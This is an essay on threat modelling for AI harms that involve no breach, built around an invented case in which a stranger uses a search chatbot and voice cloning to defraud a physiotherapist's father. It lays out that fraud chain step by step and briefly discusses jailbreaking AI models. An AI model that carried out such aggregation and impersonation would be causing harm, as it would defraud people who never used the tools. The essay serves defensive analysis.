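# Threat models for AI harms that involve no breach and no violated access control

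## What counts as a harm without a breach?

A harm without a breach is one that someone causes using only permitted access to systems and data. Nobody guesses a password, exploits a software flaw or opens a file that was closed to them. The person responsible uses ordinary tools on information anyone can read, and somebody still ends up poorer, misled or exposed. Such harms are much older than computers. Artificial intelligence makes them cheaper and easier to cause, because it can connect scattered facts about a person, imitate that person's voice or writing, and produce persuasive speech and text, all with very little money or effort.

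Describing these harms is awkward, because the working vocabulary of computer security grew up around intruders.

### The vocabulary of intrusion

Access control is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine who may read, change or use a system or its data. Examples include a password prompt and a setting that shows a photo album only to friends. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes access control as a process of "granting or denying specific requests" to obtain and use information or to enter a building. Authorisation is the permission itself. One of the definitions in NIST's entry for *authorization* describes it as the access privileges that a user, program or process holds. The glossary lists the two terms as synonyms, but it helps to distinguish the permission from the process that enforces it.

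Security traditionally protects three properties of information, which the U.S. Code defines in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information and who may pass it on. Integrity means guarding against improper change or destruction. Availability means that people can get the information promptly and reliably. An intruder damages confidentiality by copying a hospital's patient records, integrity by editing them, and availability by locking the staff out of them.

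A breach occurs when someone gets past access control or when data reaches people not authorised to have it. *Data Breach*, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, defines a breach by unauthorised access to data, so an attack that only knocks a website offline does not qualify. According to *Personal data breach* on Guichet.lu, the Luxembourg government's information portal, the European definition also covers security failures that lead to the accidental loss or alteration of personal data.

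Here, a threat model is a structured account of who could cause harm, to whom, by what steps, at what cost, and what would stop them, which is broader than the usual meaning. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* describes a risk assessment of the attack and defence sides of "a logical entity". Its examples are a piece of data, an application, a host, a system and an environment, but not a person.

### Three tests, and the case of Ana

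A harm without a breach has to pass three tests:

- **Permission.** The person who caused the harm had permission to use every system involved. Either the system was open to everybody, or it admitted that person on their own account.
- **Reach.** That person could lawfully reach every piece of data involved.
- **Harm.** Someone was worse off all the same.

Permission and reach concern only access. Neither requires the conduct as a whole to be legal, so an act can pass every test and still be fraudulent.

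In an invented case, a stranger wants to get money from the family of Ana, a physiotherapist whose conference talk is on a public video site, where the organisers posted it. He uses an ordinary AI chatbot with web search to gather public information. Her clinic's staff page gives her full name and town. A cousin's open post wishes her father a happy seventieth birthday by name, and an old club newsletter prints the father's phone number. Ana herself has posted publicly that she is in Lisbon for the week. The stranger then pays for a voice-cloning account in his own name, uploads a short clip of the talk, and gets a synthetic voice that sounds like hers. He calls the father from his own phone and says, in Ana's voice, that she has lost her bag and needs €2,000 today. The father logs in to his bank and sends the money.

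Every step passes the permission and reach tests. The staff page, the birthday post, the newsletter, Ana's own post and the video are all on the open web. The chatbot and the cloning service served a customer in good standing, and the phone network carried a subscriber's call. The father was entitled to move the money and made the transfer through his own login. The harm test is clearly met, because the father lost €2,000 and a stranger used Ana's voice to rob her family. Ana and her father are both subjects, meaning the people harmed, and neither used the AI tools.

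The case leaves the three security properties almost intact. Nobody lost access to anything, so availability held. Confidentiality also held, because there was no restriction to break. Every definition in NIST's entry for *confidentiality* contains the word "authorized" or "unauthorized", and nobody needs authorisation to read a clinic's staff page. Integrity is less clear-cut, because the U.S. Code includes authenticity under integrity and the voice on the phone was not authentic. But the statute is about protecting information and information systems, and no system in the story was responsible for authenticating the voice. If the stranger had played the clone to a bank that identifies its customers by voice, he would have got past access control, and the case would be an ordinary breach.

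### Breaking a rule is not breaking in

Suppose the cloning service forbids customers from copying a voice without the speaker's consent. The stranger has then broken the service's usage policy, but he still passes the permission test. Access control determines whether people can get into a system, while a usage policy governs what they may do once they are inside.

Official definitions cover events with and without a breach, sometimes under one term. The U.S. Code defines an "incident" as either an event that jeopardises confidentiality, integrity or availability without lawful authority, or a violation of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. A federal agency can therefore have an incident even if nobody has bypassed a security control, so a report of an incident does not establish that a breach took place.

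A long lawsuit over scraping, the automated copying of web pages, shows both kinds of rule. The data analytics company hiQ Labs copied public profiles from the professional network LinkedIn, although it had accepted a user agreement that forbids scraping. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corp* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals distinguished computers open to the general public, computers that require permission the visitor has, and computers that require permission the visitor lacks. It put public profiles in the first category because a computer hosting public pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". This ruling was preliminary and addressed whether hiQ had raised serious questions. In November 2022, a lower court held that LinkedIn could enforce its bans on scraping and fake profiles under contract law. By then, according to the law firm Proskauer's *hiQ and LinkedIn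 Reach Proposed Settlement in Landmark Scraping Case* (2022), hiQ had won on unauthorised access to public data but faced a ruling that it had breached the user agreement. The parties then agreed to a $500,000 judgment against hiQ, which also covered its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages, according to the National Law Review's *LinkedIn's Data Scraping Battle with hiQ Labs Ends with Proposed Judgment*.

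### Hard cases

**Scraping public pages against a site's terms** falls inside the definition, but using a fake account to scrape pages behind a login falls outside it. Technical blocks are harder to classify. LinkedIn told the court that it stopped about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day, partly by slowing or refusing requests from suspicious internet addresses. The judges doubted that blocking one visitor from a page open to everyone else makes that visitor's access unauthorised. But in the plain sense of the term, a mechanism that refuses requests is an access control, and someone who disguises their traffic to get round it no longer has permission, so these cases are better left outside the definition.

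The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024), signed by sixteen privacy regulators, restates that publicly accessible personal information remains subject to privacy law in most jurisdictions, and that mass scraping of it can be a reportable data breach in many. Where such scraping counts as a breach, a bulk harvest of profiles falls outside the definition, regardless of the terms of service. The stranger who opens a handful of pages about Ana still falls within it. He may well break privacy law by what he does with the facts afterwards, but he could lawfully open each page, which is all the reach test requires.

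**Leaked data that someone else reposts** fails the reach test. Suppose a thief copies the clinic's patient list and posts it on an open forum, where the stranger finds it. The stranger has bypassed no access control, and the forum looks to him like any other public page. But the data has reached someone not authorised to have it, which is what a breach is, and each new copy extends the original breach. Excluding this case also makes practical sense because the clinic's security team had a chance to prevent the theft, so ordinary security methods can detect the harm at its source. If the stranger could have done the same harm without the leaked list, it still counts as a harm without a breach.

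**Jailbreaking** means wording requests so that an AI model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Harm done this way usually counts as harm without a breach, because the jailbreaker has broken the usage policy of a system they were entitled to use. A refusal resembles access control in that it does, in NIST's phrase, deny a specific request to obtain information. But access control depends on who is asking, while a refusal usually depends on what they ask for, so any other customer who typed the same words could expect much the same answer. Jailbreaking does violate access control if it makes an AI assistant hand over another customer's records or opens a capability that the developer reserves for vetted users.

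**An employee who misuses legitimate access** falls outside this category, and official definitions are most explicit about this case. NIST's entry for *breach* covers an authorised user who accesses personal information "for an other than authorized purpose", although the Supreme Court has read US computer-misuse law as not covering a police sergeant who ran a licence-plate search for money. A clerk who looks up a neighbour's file passes the permission test, since the login is the clerk's own, but fails the reach test. The clerk's purpose matters because the file is closed to anyone without permission, and the clerk's permission covers only the job. The scraper's user agreement also limits what the data is for, but a public page needs no permission, so the scraper does not exceed one by using the data for another purpose.

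If an app reads a user's photos after the user tapped "allow", and takes only what the request described, any resulting harm counts as a harm without a breach. The phone requested permission and the owner gave it, so the access control worked. If the app then infers from the photos that the user is pregnant or in debt, and the user is harmed as a result, no security log will show anything wrong. Much depends on whether the user understood the request. If the law treats the consent as invalid, the app had no lawful access, and the case no longer belongs in this category. A later theft of the same photos from the company's servers would be a breach, whatever the user had agreed to.

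**A phishing email that leads to a break-in** falls outside the definition, which requires every step to pass. The email itself passes because it is impersonation sent over an open channel, and nobody has bypassed an access control by the time the victim replies. The sender then logs in with the victim's password. IEEE describes phishing as giving attackers "legitimate login paths", but although the system accepts the password, the sender has no permission to use it, so this step fails. An email that persuades the victim to send money directly, without a stolen password, falls within the definition and is a written version of Ana's case.

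### Aggregation, impersonation and persuasion

The stranger did three different things to Ana's family, and they are the three main kinds of harm without a breach.

Aggregation is combining separately harmless facts into a profile that reveals what none of them shows alone. The cousin's birthday post and the club newsletter are each harmless, but together with the note about Lisbon they give a name, a number and a week when Ana cannot visit in person. The work of finding and joining such facts used to protect people, which is known as practical obscurity. Aggregation does not strictly require AI. New Design Congress' *On Weaponised Design*, an essay from 2018, recounts how a technology reporter found a friend's home address by watching her posts appear on Snapchat's new map and comparing the spot with Google's street photographs. The app had worked as its designers intended. The essay's term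 for this, "weaponised design", covers harm to users "within the defined bounds of a designed system". This is closely related to Ana's case, but it concerns a platform's own users, and Ana was not a user of anything that hurt her.

Impersonation is presenting words, a voice or an image as a real person's without that person's consent. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication. It is manipulation when it works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, as it did with the father. These kinds of harm often occur together, but each can do damage on its own. A stalker can harm someone using only a profile of them. A faked recording can humiliate someone even if every listener suspects it is fake, and a chatbot can talk a pensioner into a ruinous investment without impersonating anyone.

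*NIST Privacy Framework* (Lefkovitz, 2020) shows two overlapping circles of risk. One covers risks from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the other covers privacy risks from data processing, whether or not a security incident has occurred. Aggregation falls mostly in the part of the privacy circle outside the overlap. NIST released a draft update in April 2025 that adds AI, according to the law firm Jones Day's *NIST Updates Its Privacy Framework to Address AI*. The draft, as quoted in *An updated NIST Privacy Framework*, a commentary from the privacy profession's association, IAPP, warns that an AI system could reveal things about people by "estimating individuals' personal attributes", and mentions this in the same sentence as outright attacks. Persuasion fits the circles less well, since a person can lose their savings to a convincing lie that used no personal data.

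## Why do security frameworks built around intrusion miss these harms?

An intrusion-based security framework defines a threat as accessing, changing or disrupting a system without authorisation. Most of the methods that companies and governments use to look for threats work this way. A competent team could apply them to every system in Ana's case and find almost nothing to report. This gap begins with the official definitions.

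### Where "unauthorized" enters

NIST's entry for *threat* collects 22 definitions, 14 of which contain the word "unauthorized". The typical definition starts with any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations or assets, individuals, or in some versions the nation. It then requires the harm to come "through an information system via unauthorized access", through the destruction, disclosure or modification of information, or through denial of service. The father's €2,000 loss meets the first part of the definition because it is a harm to an individual. It does not meet the second, because nobody in the story gained unauthorized access to anything, and nobody destroyed, leaked or altered any information.

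A few of the other eight definitions are wide enough to include him. One NIST publication on systems engineering defines a threat as a potential cause of "unacceptable asset loss", and the father's money is an asset on any ordinary reading. Another drops the word "unauthorized" but covers only harm to "organizational operations", which excludes harm to a family. NIST uses the narrow wording in its main catalogue of security controls and its guide to risk assessment.

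NIST's usual definition of *vulnerability* has the same limit. It describes a weakness in an information system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation. Several versions add that exploiting the weakness leads to a violation of the system's security policy. The stranger exploited a father's readiness to believe his daughter's voice, which is not a property of any information system. Here too NIST has a broader variant, a weakness that someone can exploit "to produce an adverse effect", and the father's trust would count under that one.

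### STRIDE, step by step

STRIDE is one of the best-known methods for finding threats in software. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it at Microsoft in 1999, and its name stands for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), it has only four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (files and databases), data flows (the arrows between elements) and external entities (people, or any code outside the designers' control). The analyst then marks trust boundaries, often as dashed red lines, where data passes between zones that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Calls that cross these boundaries often need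 authentication and authorisation, according to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*.

Next, the analyst checks whether each of the six threats could affect each element. Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007) pairs each threat with the security property it violates; tampering, for example, violates integrity. Microsoft had previously asked its developers to brainstorm, and Shostack reports that adding some structure worked much better.

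Suppose the voice-cloning company in Ana's case does this properly. Its diagram shows a customer, a process that generates speech, and a store of saved voices. One arrow carries an audio clip and text from the customer into the service, and another carries the finished audio back. A trust boundary separates the customer from everything else. Ana's voice appears only as an audio file that a customer uploaded. The diagram leaves out her father because it ends when the audio reaches the customer, and it leaves out the public pages about the family because they are on other people's websites.

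The result is much the same if the clinic, the phone company and the bank each carry out the exercise on their own systems:

| Threat | Property it negates | Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | The stranger used his own accounts and phone, and the father used his own bank login. |
| Tampering | Integrity | Nobody changed a stored file or a message in transit. |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The cloning service has the stranger's name, the phone company has his number, and the bank has a record of the transfer. |
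| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Every page was already open to everyone. |
| Denial of service | Availability | Every service kept running. |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | The stranger never had more rights than an ordinary customer. |

The repudiation row is unusual because the evidence against the stranger is excellent. A police officer with the right warrants could reconstruct the whole fraud from company records. Under STRIDE, this rightly counts as a success, but the records help only after the money is gone.

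Microsoft has defined spoofing in different ways. Its *Threat Modeling Tool threats* defines it as illegally obtaining and using another user's authentication information, such as a password, which the stranger did not do. But Shostack's chart defines it as "Impersonating something or someone else", and the definition in Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* is similarly broad. Under these broader definitions, the call to the father was plainly spoofing.

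The broad definition still produces no finding, because the analyst applies it to the elements of a diagram. In STRIDE-per-element, the common version of the method, the analyst asks all six questions about running code but only two about an external entity, such as a user. These are whether someone could impersonate the user to the system and whether the user could later deny having done something. Neither question covers whether someone might deceive, expose or rob the user.

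If a family drew a diagram of itself, the father would be a process that accepts spoken requests and pays out money, and Ana would be an external entity whose identity he ought to check. Applying STRIDE to this diagram would immediately flag spoofing. The method therefore has a suitable category for impersonation and lacks only a diagram to apply it to. It is less useful for the other kinds of harm. A diagram would not reveal a false identity when a chatbot talks a pensioner into a ruinous investment under its own name, or an information disclosure when a stalker builds a profile from public web pages.

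### LINDDUN and the privacy of data flows

LINDDUN is STRIDE's counterpart for privacy. Its seven threats are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Non-repudiation is a protection in STRIDE but a threat in LINDDUN. Das Chowdhury, Sameen and colleagues explain in *Threat Models over Space and Time* (2023) that this is because a person's privacy may depend on plausible deniability.

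The vocabulary of threat modeling describes aggregation well. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (Liao, Bellemans and colleagues, 2026) defines linking as associating data items or user actions "to learn more about an individual or group". MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a guide for web developers, suggests asking whether someone could reveal identities by combining publicly available data. A clinic's web team that considered this question might remove surnames from the staff page.

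LINDDUN's diagram has the same problem, because it usually covers one organisation's data flows. In the worked example in NIST's *Question 2*, the analyst assesses each flow separately as a source, a movement of data and a destination. The clinic can draw the flow from its staff records to its website, but not the cousin's birthday post or the club newsletter, which never pass through its systems. The harm came from joining those pages together.

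The chatbot's developer is better placed, because all the pages pass through its system when the stranger searches. Liao and colleagues adapted LINDDUN for generative AI by reviewing research papers and working through a human-resources chatbot with three threat-modelling researchers. They derived six common attacker models from the papers, and each model describes a kind of leakage. The most common, found in 45% of the papers, involves a user who gets a system to reveal its training data or hidden instructions. Others involve a provider that collects too much from its users, or an AI agent that exposes a user's files. None of the six describes a customer who asks a chatbot to collect what the open web already shows about somebody else.

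Liao and colleagues did add a category for persuasion, which they call "Interference with personal decision making". It covers chatbots that echo people's biases or push them towards drastic decisions, such as leaving a partner or harming themselves. In an example they invented, a chatbot tells an employee that their holiday is approved and later denies having said so. The category extends privacy modelling to harm without a breach, but in all these examples the person harmed is the one talking to the chatbot, whereas Ana's father never used one.

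### Catalogues of attacks

Some security tools start from what attackers do instead of from a diagram. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the best known, a catalogue called ATT&CK that groups attackers' techniques by goal. One goal, Reconnaissance, covers almost everything the stranger did to prepare: searching social media, using search engines, and collecting names and other details about people.

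ATT&CK's Reconnaissance page treats this research as preparation, describing attackers who gather information "to plan future operations". Its examples include planning Initial Access (the stage at which an intruder first gets into a network) and setting objectives for after a compromise. The information is mostly about a "victim organization", including its infrastructure and staff. The page does list voice calls that use impersonation and false urgency, much like the call to Ana's father, but those calls aim to extract information, whereas the stranger wanted money.

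This ordering affects the advice to defenders. MITRE warns that searches of open websites are so common that detecting them would produce many false alarms, and that much of this activity happens where the target organisation cannot see it. It therefore suggests concentrating on related stages, such as Initial Access. MITRE's (2020) entry on search engines says that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique because it takes place outside "the scope of enterprise defenses and controls". This is sensible advice for a company, which will have another chance to catch an attacker at the login page. It does not suit a family, which has no login page and for whom the next stage after reconnaissance is the phone call.

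CAPEC, another MITRE catalogue, describes general patterns of attack, and its entry 212, "Functionality Misuse", comes closer. CERT.hr's *Functionality Misuse*, a copy of the entry hosted by Croatia's computer emergency team, describes an attacker who uses a legitimate capability of an application, without altering it, in a way its makers did not intend. That could describe the voice-cloning step, but the entry also requires "a negative technical impact", often access to sensitive data that the attacker had no right to see. The cloning service suffered no such impact, because it produced a good copy of a voice for a paying customer.

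The catalogue closest to Ana's case is MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), which lists attacks on and with AI systems. Its July 2026 version has an entry called "External Harms", which covers financial harm, including fraud, and harm to reputations, users and society. But the entry begins with attackers who "abuse their access to a victim system". An analyst at the cloning company could file Ana's case there by treating the company's product as the victim system, although the product worked perfectly and the company earned a fee.

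A newer ATLAS entry from April 2026, "Deepfake-Assisted Phishing", fits without such stretching. It describes criminals who clone a voice from a few seconds of public audio and persuade people to transfer funds. One incident it cites is a scam that used an AI-generated voice on the contacts of Drica Moraes, a Brazilian actress, which is essentially what happened in Ana's case. Security catalogues therefore do not ignore this harm altogether. But MITRE still places the entry within the intrusion model, filing it under phishing, which it defines as sending messages "to gain access to victim systems", and listing "Enterprise" as its only platform. Defenders who read ATLAS will learn that the fraud exists, but the father will not read a catalogue written for organisations.

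### The same assumption in law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or who exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant who had used his own valid login to run a licence-plate search for money, against his department's rules. The majority held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from files, databases or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them. Van Buren was entitled to access the licence-plate database, so searching it for a corrupt purpose did not violate the Act.

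In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court majority treated liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a question of whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person can or cannot access a system or an area within it. The majority left open whether contracts and policies can count as gates or only technical barriers do. In 2022, the appeals court in hiQ v. LinkedIn applied the same analogy and reasoned that LinkedIn's public profiles have no gate.

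If Ana's family lived in the United States, these rulings would leave the stranger largely outside the Act, the law people think of first when a crime involves computers. The pages he read were open to anyone, and he was allowed to use the chatbot and the cloning service as a customer. Even the Act's fraud provision applies only to someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. The *Van Buren* majority also noted that the Act defines damage and loss mainly in terms of technological harm, such as corrupted files, and found those definitions a poor fit for the misuse of information that someone was entitled to see. The stranger has still committed fraud, which other laws cover.

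Duties to notify people also apply only when there is a breach. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation to report a breach of personal data to the regulator within 72 hours, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected. Ana's case involved no breach, so the clinic has nothing to report, and the cloning service need not tell Ana under these rules that a customer has copied her voice. Such harms therefore do not appear in breach statistics, which makes it harder to know how common they are.

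### Four separate causes

In *TRACE*, Beyer (2026) compares nine threat-modelling methods and finds that almost all of them assume "authorisation equals safety." Under this assumption, a system is behaving correctly if every permission check passes, and only people without authorisation pose a threat. Beyer works for a security firm and is proposing a rival method, so he has a reason to stress existing methods' failings, but STRIDE and the US statute support his claim. His main concern is the insider, such as an administrator who drains an organisation's funds while acting within their formal permissions. The stranger held no authority over anyone, and his case shows several weaknesses that the insider's does not.

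Security methods protect systems. Microsoft's guidance defines an asset as "something of value in a system", with examples ranging from medical images to credit card data. The father's savings were in a system, and the bank protected them well from everyone but him. Once he had decided to send the money, the bank's protection helped the stranger, because it ensured that a properly authenticated instruction went through. An administrator who steals, by contrast, is attacking something on the organisation's own list of assets.

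Microsoft's list of intangible assets includes customer trust and user privacy, but Ana was neither a customer nor a user of the cloning service. A company has a contract with its users, can contact them, and loses money when they leave in anger. None of this applied to Ana, whose voice was uploaded by someone else. A user manipulated by a chatbot is also harmed without a breach, but that user can complain to the company, and LINDDUN's new category describes what happened.

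The cloning service also has no flaw to patch, because copying a voice faithfully is the product. Microsoft's process expects a team to record the vulnerability behind each threat, assign someone to fix it, and test the fix. When criminals steal passwords, for example, a company can require a second proof of identity at login. If the cloning service's engineers made its copies less convincing, they would hinder the stranger, but also a patient who wants to preserve her voice before she loses it to illness.

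Finally, no log entry looks abnormal. The clinic's web server recorded a visit to a staff page, the cloning service recorded an upload, the phone company recorded a call, and the bank recorded a payment. Each company sees thousands of these every day. The sequence would look suspicious to anyone who could see all of it, but each company holds only one piece and has good reasons, including privacy law, not to share it. The bank has the best chance of noticing, because its fraud checks may flag a payment to an unfamiliar account, but those checks look for unusual spending, not intruders. Logs can look equally normal when an employee misuses a legitimate login, but then the employer holds all the records and can investigate.

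These causes need different remedies. Sharing records between companies would help with the last one but wouldn't address the absence of a flaw. If the cloning company listed Ana's interests among its assets, it would have a reason to act, but it still couldn't tell the stranger's upload from a legitimate one.

### The argument for a narrow scope

Security professionals limit their scope on purpose, which is a good answer to much of this criticism. Microsoft advises teams to concentrate on the system they are building or connect to directly, to reserve at least two hours for the meeting, and to divide the system into smaller parts if that is not enough. Shostack's chart was for teams working on boxed software. Checking every element for six threats already takes a long time, and a team that also had to consider everything people might do with public facts would never finish. It also could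 not act on most of what it found. For example, a clinic cannot take down a cousin's birthday post. Beyer accepts this, writing that the gaps he identifies are not defects in the methods "within their design scope".

The frameworks can also cover more of these harms when teams don't apply them mechanically. Microsoft warns that STRIDE is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. It tells teams to ask how someone might abuse a feature and to question the assumption "that all authenticated users have benign intent". A cloning company that took this advice would quickly think of Ana's case. *AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and includes such harms from the start. It divides the subject into what happens inside information systems and what happens to people outside them. The second part covers harm that malicious users cause with AI "that is functioning properly",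 and the paper includes even non-users among the people whom AI security now concerns.

Das Chowdhury and colleagues show what can happen when designers define the scope too narrowly. Many messaging companies treat the security of a user's own device as outside their responsibility, which is reasonable if the attacker is a distant eavesdropper but less so if an abusive partner can pick up the user's laptop. The researchers copied the stored data of six messaging apps' desktop versions from one computer to another, as someone with brief access to the machine could, and found that some of the apps were vulnerable. Once they redrew the trust boundaries, STRIDE and LINDDUN described these threats without new categories. This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to extend the existing methods, but it does not show that they can cover someone who takes nothing, because the partner in this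 experiment is still an intruder who takes data without permission.

Widening the scope also has drawbacks. Security teams mostly know how to restrict access, and the obvious way to restrict access to public information is to make it private. That would obstruct the stranger, but also journalists, researchers and people looking for lost relatives. In *hiQ*, the appeals court worried that companies such as LinkedIn could create information monopolies if they alone decided who could collect data their users had made public. The *Van Buren* majority similarly worried that, if breaking any rule on computer use were a federal crime, an employee who read the news on a work computer could be a criminal. And if every lie told over the phone counts as a security incident, the security team's reports will be much less useful for telling whether anyone is breaking in.

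The case for a narrow scope is convincing for the clinic, which published ordinary information and could have done little about its use. It is much weaker for the cloning company, which could see the upload, knew that its product imitates real people, and set the terms on which customers used it. From a clean STRIDE analysis, the company's managers could conclude that outsiders will struggle to break in, but not that the product is safe for people like Ana. Someone at the company should be responsible for finding out whether it is, even if they don't work in security. Responsibility for aggregation is harder to assign, because the clinic, the cousin, the club and Ana herself each published one harmless fact, and only the stranger and his chatbot had all of them.

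## What does a threat model contain when nobody breaks in?

Whoever took on that job at the cloning company would need a method that starts with the people a product could hurt. Several such methods exist, and each drops part of the assumption that an attacker is an intruder.

### Methods that dropped the intruder

Software teams plan features by writing use cases, which describe how someone uses a system to get something done. In 1999, John McDermott and Chris Fox proposed writing abuse cases as well. An abuse case is a complete interaction between a system and the people using it that ends in harm to the system, to one of those people, or to someone else with a stake in it. The definition includes break-ins but does not require one. The cloning company could write an abuse case in one sentence: a customer uploads a clip of a woman's voice and uses the copy to get money from her father.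 However, the format includes no method for finding such cases, and engineers who have never heard of voice fraud are unlikely to write this one.

For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors of partner abuse in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who work with survivors, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. Most of the attacks participants described needed only basic computing skills. Many involved what the paper calls a UI-bound adversary, someone who is logged in and does harm using only the ordinary user interface.

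Some of these abusers had guessed a password or forced their partner to reveal it, which is a breach. Others were authorized to log in. One survivor's husband had bought her phone and registered it in his name, and the phone company would not transfer it to her. Twenty-seven participants described abusers who controlled the victim's accounts, often through a family phone plan whose bills listed her calls. Some abusers needed no access, and sent hundreds of messages a day from their own phones or placed fake advertisements that brought strangers to a woman's door.

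Freed and colleagues suggest that companies review new features from the abuser's point of view. For instance, showing a user's recent locations on an app's welcome page may help an abuser a great deal and ordinary users very little, so the designers could remove the feature.

Slupska and Tanczer (2021), in *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, turned these findings into a procedure. They kept Shostack's four questions about software: what are you building, what can go wrong, what should you do about it, and did you do a decent job? But they asked what could go wrong for a person as well as for a system. Their example is a smart lock with an Owner account, which controls who else may enter, and Guest accounts with fewer rights. An abusive man who holds the Owner account can read a log of when his partner comes and goes. He can also unlock the door just before she gets home, so that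 she doubts whether she ever locked it. Both are authorised uses of the lock, so Slupska and Tanczer's remedies change what authorised people can do, for example by giving all residents equal rights.

Abusive partners usually know their victims well. In the talk *Abusability Testing* (2019), Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed more broadly that technology companies take abuse of their products as seriously as security. A Wired article about the talk, reproduced by MacSurfer, describes abusability as the possibility that users "could exploit their tech to harm others". The people harmed may not be customers, so an abusability test at the cloning company would have to consider Ana.

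All these methods examine one product at a time. In *Entanglements and Exploits*, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) argue that malicious people now exploit the entanglement of social and technical systems, and that threats to a community can emerge from interactions among those involved. Their framework, sociotechnical security, can be used to protect a community, whereas older frameworks protect a state or a bounded information system. Ana's case is similar on a small scale. Web search, voice cloning and the telephone are each fairly harmless, but they became dangerous when one man combined them with a father's trust in his daughter.

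Some recent work still starts from a system's data flows, including *PriMod4AI* (Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues, 2026), which adds attacks on trained models to LINDDUN.

### How a flow of public facts can be wrong

A threat model also needs a way to identify harmful uses of information that was already public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity provides one. It defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, and what counts as appropriate depends on the norms of the setting the information came from. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow: sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from sender to recipient, such as "in confidence" or "for this purpose only".

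Applied to Ana, the parameters separate two flows that a public-or-private test would treat alike:

| Parameter | The clinic's staff page | The stranger's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic | The clinic, a cousin, a club and Ana, through a chatbot |
| Recipient | People looking for a physiotherapist | A man planning a fraud |
| Subject | Ana | Ana and her father |
| Information type | Her name, job and town | Her family ties, her father's phone number and the week she is away |
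| Transmission principle | Patients may use it to find and contact her | The stranger may use it for anything |

Every fact in the right-hand column came from a public page. The information flow is still wrong, because the clinic published Ana's name so that patients could find her, and the cousin's post was a birthday greeting. Chen and colleagues regard using information beyond the purpose it was shared for as the central violation in their model.

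People disagree about the norms. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated profiles assembled from many sources as more invasive than facts inferred from a single source. But their answers on whether investigating public information violates privacy at all ranged from no invasion to a severe one. A reporter who combines public records about a minister's property also moves facts out of their original setting, and many people would defend that. An analyst can use contextual integrity to describe precisely what changed between two information flows, but someone still has to argue that the change was wrong. That is easy in the case of Ana's father and harder for an employer reading a candidate's old posts.

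### A stranger, some publishers and a subject

Chen and colleagues' threat model has three parties. The adversary is a stranger who knows little more than the target's full name and affiliation, and has a search engine and systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The stranger succeeds by finding many accurate, sensitive facts.

The publishers are universities, employers, community groups and sometimes the victim, and they don't know they are making the profile possible. A university newsletter that announces scholarship winners has a legitimate purpose and usually contains nothing sensitive on its own, so its editors see no reason to delete it years later.

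The third party, the victim, can't stop a stranger from reading public pages or easily make every publisher remove them. Chen and colleagues conclude that victims' main defensive goal therefore becomes awareness, which means finding out what is exposed, where it came from and how serious it is. If Ana had known about all four pages behind the profile, she could have deleted her own post and perhaps persuaded her cousin to hide another, but the club newsletter might have stayed online.

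This model covers the first half of Ana's case almost exactly, but it stops once the stranger has a profile, and her father lost his money in the second half. Chen and colleagues mention phishing, harassment and stalking as possible consequences without modelling the steps that lead to them. A fuller model has to include the steps up to the harm itself and the number of people the same method could reach.

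### The completed model

The table below combines these methods into nine parts and fills them in for Ana's case. The stranger's time, costs and success rates are invented to show how the parts fit together.

| Part | What the analyst records | Ana's case (all figures illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who acts, why, and with what resources | A stranger who wants money and can spend 40 hours |
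| Subject | Who gets hurt, including people who never used the product | Ana and her father |
| Data publishers | Who made the facts and recordings available, and for what purpose | The clinic, the cousin, the club and Ana, who published the facts in the profile, and the organisers who posted the video of her talk; none intended harm |
| Permitted capabilities | Which tools and data the actor may use | Open web pages, a chatbot with search, a paid cloning account and a phone |
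| Chain of steps | What happens, in order | Choose a family, collect facts, copy a voice, call the father, receive the transfer |
| Cost per target | Time and money for each attempt | 30 minutes and €0.25 in fees with AI; 2 hours without it |
| Number of targets | How many people the actor can try | 80 families with AI; 20 without it |
| Harm | What each subject loses, and how often | €2,000 per successful call, with 5% of calls succeeding with AI and 2% without it; also Ana's distress, which has no price |
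| Points of intervention | Who could interrupt which step | The chatbot's developer during the search, the cloning company at the upload, the bank at the transfer, or the father by calling Ana back |

A conventional diagram of the cloning service would leave out the subject and data publisher rows. The cost row matters because permitted actions leave no barrier to get past, so the stranger is limited mostly by his time.

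These entries make it possible to calculate uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with an AI system than with the tools they already had:

**Uplift = expected harm with the AI system − expected harm with existing tools**

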